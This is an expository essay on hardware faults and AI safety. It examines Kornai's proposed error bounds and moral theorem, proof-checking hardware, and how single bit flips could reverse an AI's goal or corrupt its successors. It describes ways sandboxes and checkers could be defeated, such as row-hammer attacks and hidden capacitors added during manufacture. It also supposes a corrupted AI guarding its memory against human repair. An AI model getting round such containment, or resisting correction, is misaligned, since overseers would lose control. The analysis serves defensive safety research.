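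The better reason is common-cause failure. Suppose something makes all nine copies err in the same way once in a million years. The computers perform about 3 × 10²² operations in that time, so the error rate per operation cannot fall below about 3 × 10⁻²³, which is about 10⁵⁰ times the calculated figure. Adding more copies would not lower this limit. Nobody can show that such events happen less than once in a million years, because electronic computers have existed for less than a century.

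Another commenter in the discussion of Kornai's paper recalled an old analogy. Trees sometimes fall on houses and crush laptops, and every transistor in the laptop fails at once. Such accidents are rare, but they still add far more to a transistor's average failure rate than very strict limits would allow. The commenter wondered whether a limit per logical operation misses something important about failures that happen together. It does, because these shared accidents put 10⁻⁶⁴ out of reach even though many of them could not cause a wrong action, since a crushed laptop no longer works. An average over all failures counts them the same as failures that do cause one.

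### A theorem in place of a safety device

Kornai concludes that at least one paper in a million in mathematics and physics is wrong. He bases this on three serious mistakes that went unnoticed for a time and on the assumption that researchers have published at most three million papers in these fields. He worries most about long proofs, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, a result in algebra that takes up some 20,000 pages and that only a couple of hundred people can judge.

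He therefore wants to rely on short proofs, like that of the first Sylow theorem, also from algebra. Two people wrote a machine-checkable proof of it in two weeks, in 350 lines. He expects that most people who know the proof would gladly bet their lives on it to win $100. Someone who values their life at $10 million should accept that bet if the theorem has less than a one in 100,000 chance of being false. That is strong confidence, but the allowed chance of error is still far larger than 10⁻⁶⁴.

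The theorem he wants for AI comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that anyone who acts for a purpose must respect other people's freedom and well-being or else contradict themselves.

1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I could not act for any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
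4. My only ground for the claim is that I act for purposes, so I must grant the same right to everyone else who does.

Philosophers dispute the argument, and Kornai quotes one who thinks it "just has to be wrong". Kornai proposes to settle the dispute by turning the argument into a formal proof. If the proof succeeds, any AI that acts purposefully and reasons well will have to accept the conclusion, whatever its other goals.

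But the AI would do this reasoning on a physical computer. Kornai grants that an AI can never fully protect its memory, because a large enough burst of gamma rays can always reset part of it. Yet he treats an AI that has protected itself successfully as equivalent to its system of logic. This is inconsistent with the first half of his argument, which rejects physical interlocks because no hardware achieves an error rate as low as one in 10⁶⁴ operations. The same objection applies to the hardware that carries out the AI's moral reasoning. Fetzer's argument about program verification also applies here, and the stakes are much higher.

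The best reply on Kornai's behalf is that a theorem holds for every agent, however bad its hardware. Nobody can use only a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle. A flipped bit might make an AI believe it has done so, but the square would still have the wrong area. Kornai makes the same point about Sylow's theorem, and adds that he could exploit an AI that was deluded about it.

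The reply works for circles because the theorem about them concerns what can exist. Gewirth's conclusion concerns what an agent can consistently deny, and an inconsistent agent can still do a great deal of harm. Under his theorem, an agent must accept the principle if it acts for purposes and reasons correctly. A hardware error can make that condition false, so logic does not prevent a malfunctioning AI from violating the principle.

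Kornai acknowledges that agents can live with contradictions, as humans do all the time, and he calls the pain of contradiction "relatively mild". He answers that more rational AIs would restrain the less rational ones. He hopes for a second theorem showing that no system of logic can gain an advantage over others unless it also proves the moral principle. Restraint by other AIs might well protect people from one corrupted AI among many healthy ones, but it is a form of redundancy, so it fails if the same fault affects most of the AIs at once.

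*Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) reports some progress from 2019, when David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised Gewirth's argument in a theorem prover. Software can therefore check that the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but not that a particular machine satisfies those premises at a given time. The 2023 paper does not return to the limit of 10⁶⁴ or to the reliability of the host.

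It proposes a safer way to experiment, which is to run the AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can act only through theorem provers and output only verified proofs. The hardware's task is then easier because it only has to keep everything except proofs from getting out. But the sandbox is still a physical barrier, and a row-hammer attack may get past it.

Kornai and colleagues also suggest treating hardware problems, such as an abnormal voltage or a failed memory parity check, as a kind of pain for the AI. An AI built to minimise these signals would have a reason to look after its memory. But a parity check misses two flipped bits in the same word, and a processor that silently miscalculates would produce no signal.

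### When the argument itself may be wrong

A claim that an AI errs only once in 10⁶⁴ operations would face another problem even if someone had a derivation for it. The derivation might contain a mistake. The total probability of failure is

P(failure) = P(failure if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose that a safety argument gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴, that the argument has a one in a million chance of being flawed, which is Kornai's own minimum for a published paper, and that the system fails with a probability of one in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The total is

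10⁻⁶⁴ + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁹.

The second term is 10⁵⁵ times the first. Improving the design from 10⁻⁶⁴ to 10⁻⁸⁰ would make no difference, while a second team that halved the chance of a flaw would halve the total risk.

Kornai's appendix derives a limit of one error in 10⁶⁴, but the published derivation contains a mistake of more than five powers of ten. The mistake did no harm because his conclusion does not depend on the exact exponent. If someone had used the number to decide that a real system was safe, a mistake of that size in the other direction could have mattered very much.

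The 10⁻⁶⁴ figure is only a requirement, and he never claimed any system had met it, but a requirement is of little use if nobody could ever be justified in declaring it met. A third commenter in the discussion said that if their degrees of confidence ever differed by 63 powers of ten, they would know they were overconfident about something.

The calculation also applies to less extreme targets. A claimed failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour for a redundant AI host depends on a model that treats failures as independent, and the chance that this model is wrong is much greater than one in a trillion.

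### Hardware that checks proofs

Another approach relies less on the AI's reasoning and more on the machines around it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that AI accelerators, drones, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous devices should contain secure hardware that checks a proof before it permits an action. An accelerator, for example, would run only programs that come with a formal proof that they obey its rules. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes only 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the checking needs only "inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware".

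This claim is reasonable for random errors. Suppose a million machines like the host above each make one silent error in 114 years, and attackers keep all of them busy with bad proofs. If one in a million of those errors turns a rejection into an acceptance, one bad proof gets through in 114 years. If two machines have to agree on each proof, the risk from independent errors becomes negligible.

Attackers can also cause hardware errors deliberately, using heat, abnormal voltage or row-hammer. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a more devious attack, in which someone adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. Each time a certain rare instruction runs, the capacitor gains a little charge, and when it is full it gives the attacker access to the system. A proof about the chip's design can't rule out this attack, because the capacitor is not in the design.

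They want to counter such attacks with protected factories, chips that are easy to inspect, and sensors for temperature, pressure, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A device that detects tampering would erase its secret keys. They concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, and that parts designed to destroy themselves give attackers a way to disable the system.

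Elsewhere they go further and write that it is "provably physically impossible" for such a system to break its rules. Their own list of unsolved problems contradicts this, because it includes bounding the errors that arise when engineers describe a physical device as a computation. Such a bound would show that the device very probably obeys its rules, which is useful but does not prove that breaking them is impossible. They also ask for methods that can prove limits on the probability of bad outcomes, and this is the more promising part of the programme for hardware.

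One argument for requiring proofs of safety uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property of a computer has no proof, the argument goes, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. But this depends on what the axioms assume about the hardware. If they assume that memory never changes by itself, a flipped bit can violate even a property that has been proved. If they allow any bit to flip at any time, hardly any useful property can be proved, but violating one might require a thousand particular bits to flip in the same second. The theorem does not distinguish such an unlikely violation from a flaw an attacker could readily exploit.

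A more practical objection is that even a buyer who can check the proof has to know that the machine's wires and transistors are arranged as the proof describes. That would take close inspection for as long as the machine is in use. Supporters of provable safety can answer that the same is true of a bridge, which engineers also trust on the basis of models, and that a checkable proof at least removes the need to trust the designer.

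That answer is right about design errors, but it doesn't cover faults from manufacturing and ageing, and large operators' records of both are discouraging. Some of the defective machines in cloud data centres passed their initial tests and became faulty later. Anyone who relies on hardware to check proofs should therefore expect to test it regularly, replace it, and use more than one model of chip.

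MIRI took a more modest position in 2013. It expected an AI without a proof to fail and thought one with a proof might work, but it did not expect anyone to prove a whole AGI correct. It mentioned the possibility of an AI built in layers, with only the top control layer simple enough for formal proof. It also thought that when Yudkowsky wrote about proofs for AI, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world.

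This position is easier to reconcile with unreliable hardware, because running three copies of a small control layer on different chips takes little hardware compared with running three copies of an entire AI. The later literature has not settled the wider dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby still considered proposals for guaranteed safety speculative. Gumbau Mezquita's 2026 result, that safety is decidable in principle on a fixed, finite machine, gives their supporters some encouragement, as long as the machine works as described.

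### One flipped sign

A well-designed AI might still have a weak point if its goal depends on a single number. For example, a robot might score each possible action by multiplying the value of the expected result by a stored number, 1, and then choose the action with the highest score. If the sign bit of that number flips, the number becomes −1, and the robot chooses the action whose expected result has the lowest value.

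| Action | Score before the flip | Score after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 5 | −5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Drive into a crowd | −100 | 100 |

After the flip, the robot drives into the crowd instead of delivering the parcel. This is much worse than an ordinary malfunction. A robot that picked at random among thousands of actions would rarely pick the worst, but this one searches for the worst action as skillfully as it used to search for the best.

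Few real systems store their goals like this. In a trained neural network, whatever serves as a goal is spread over many weights. Suppose that 1,000 weights each contribute 0.01 to the network's preference for a safe action, for a total of 10. If one of them changes sign, the total falls to 9.98. Reversing the preference would take more than 500 such flips among those 1,000 weights. A single flip has a larger effect in some compact storage formats, which use one scaling factor for a whole group of weights. If that factor changes sign, so does every weight in the group, but even a whole group is a small part of a large network.

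A goal can also be a written instruction, as it often is for language models. Computers usually store the letter *n* as 01101110 and the letter *l* as 01101100, so flipping one bit can turn "never open the valve" into "lever open the valve". The flip would have to occur before the software converts the letters into tokens. Most flips would only cause a spelling mistake, and a language model would probably still understand the instruction.

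A hardware fault could also corrupt training. Many developers train a model with a reward, a number that rates each output. If a programmer gets the sign of the reward wrong, training pushes the model towards the worst outputs. A flipped bit in a stored sign would do the same from that moment on. The programmer's mistake is probably more likely, but it is also easier to find because it remains in the code, while a flipped bit leaves the code unchanged.

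The damage depends on how long the flip lasts. If it affects a temporary value in one training step out of 100,000, the model takes one step backwards and loses about two steps of progress. If it affects a value that the program reads at every step, all the remaining training goes the wrong way. If the developers' progress chart uses the same value, it will show steady improvement, and they may not notice the problem. A separate test of the model's outputs would reveal it quickly.

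In a model that is already in use, reloading the goal from the stored file corrects a bit flip in memory, but a flip in the file itself survives a restart. The goals that a single flip can reverse are also the easiest to protect, because they fit in one number. The robot could store that number three times, with one copy inverted as in the A380's landing gear software, and compare the copies before every decision.

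### Copies and successors

An AI may also pass an error on. Suppose that each new copy has a one in a million chance of a corrupted goal. If every copy comes from the previous one, the errors accumulate, and after 1,000 generations the chance that the latest copy is corrupt is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000 ≈ 0.001.

If every copy comes from the same protected original, the chance stays at one in a million for each copy, however many generations there are. A checksum that a corrupted AI computes for its own memory does not help, because it will match the corrupted goal.

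Self-modifying systems have a similar problem. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a safe AI would have to be able to change itself in ways that are provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. Such a proof would show that the successor meets a specification. If the AI reads the specification from its own memory and a bit in it has flipped, the AI can correctly prove that its successor will pursue the wrong goal. Checking the successor against the corrupted specification would then preserve the error more reliably than careless copying would.

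Kornai expects advanced AIs to work to protect their memory, inputs, outputs, and logic from tampering. This would make a harmful flip less likely. But after a flip, the AI would be protecting the wrong goal, and the same protections would hinder people trying to repair it.

The obvious precaution is to keep the original specification on separate hardware that the AI cannot change, and to check every successor against it. Similarly, developers can check a fixed neural network's weights against a checksum recorded at release. A checksum does not work for an AI that keeps learning, because its weights are supposed to change and the checksum can't show whether learning or a flipped bit changed them.
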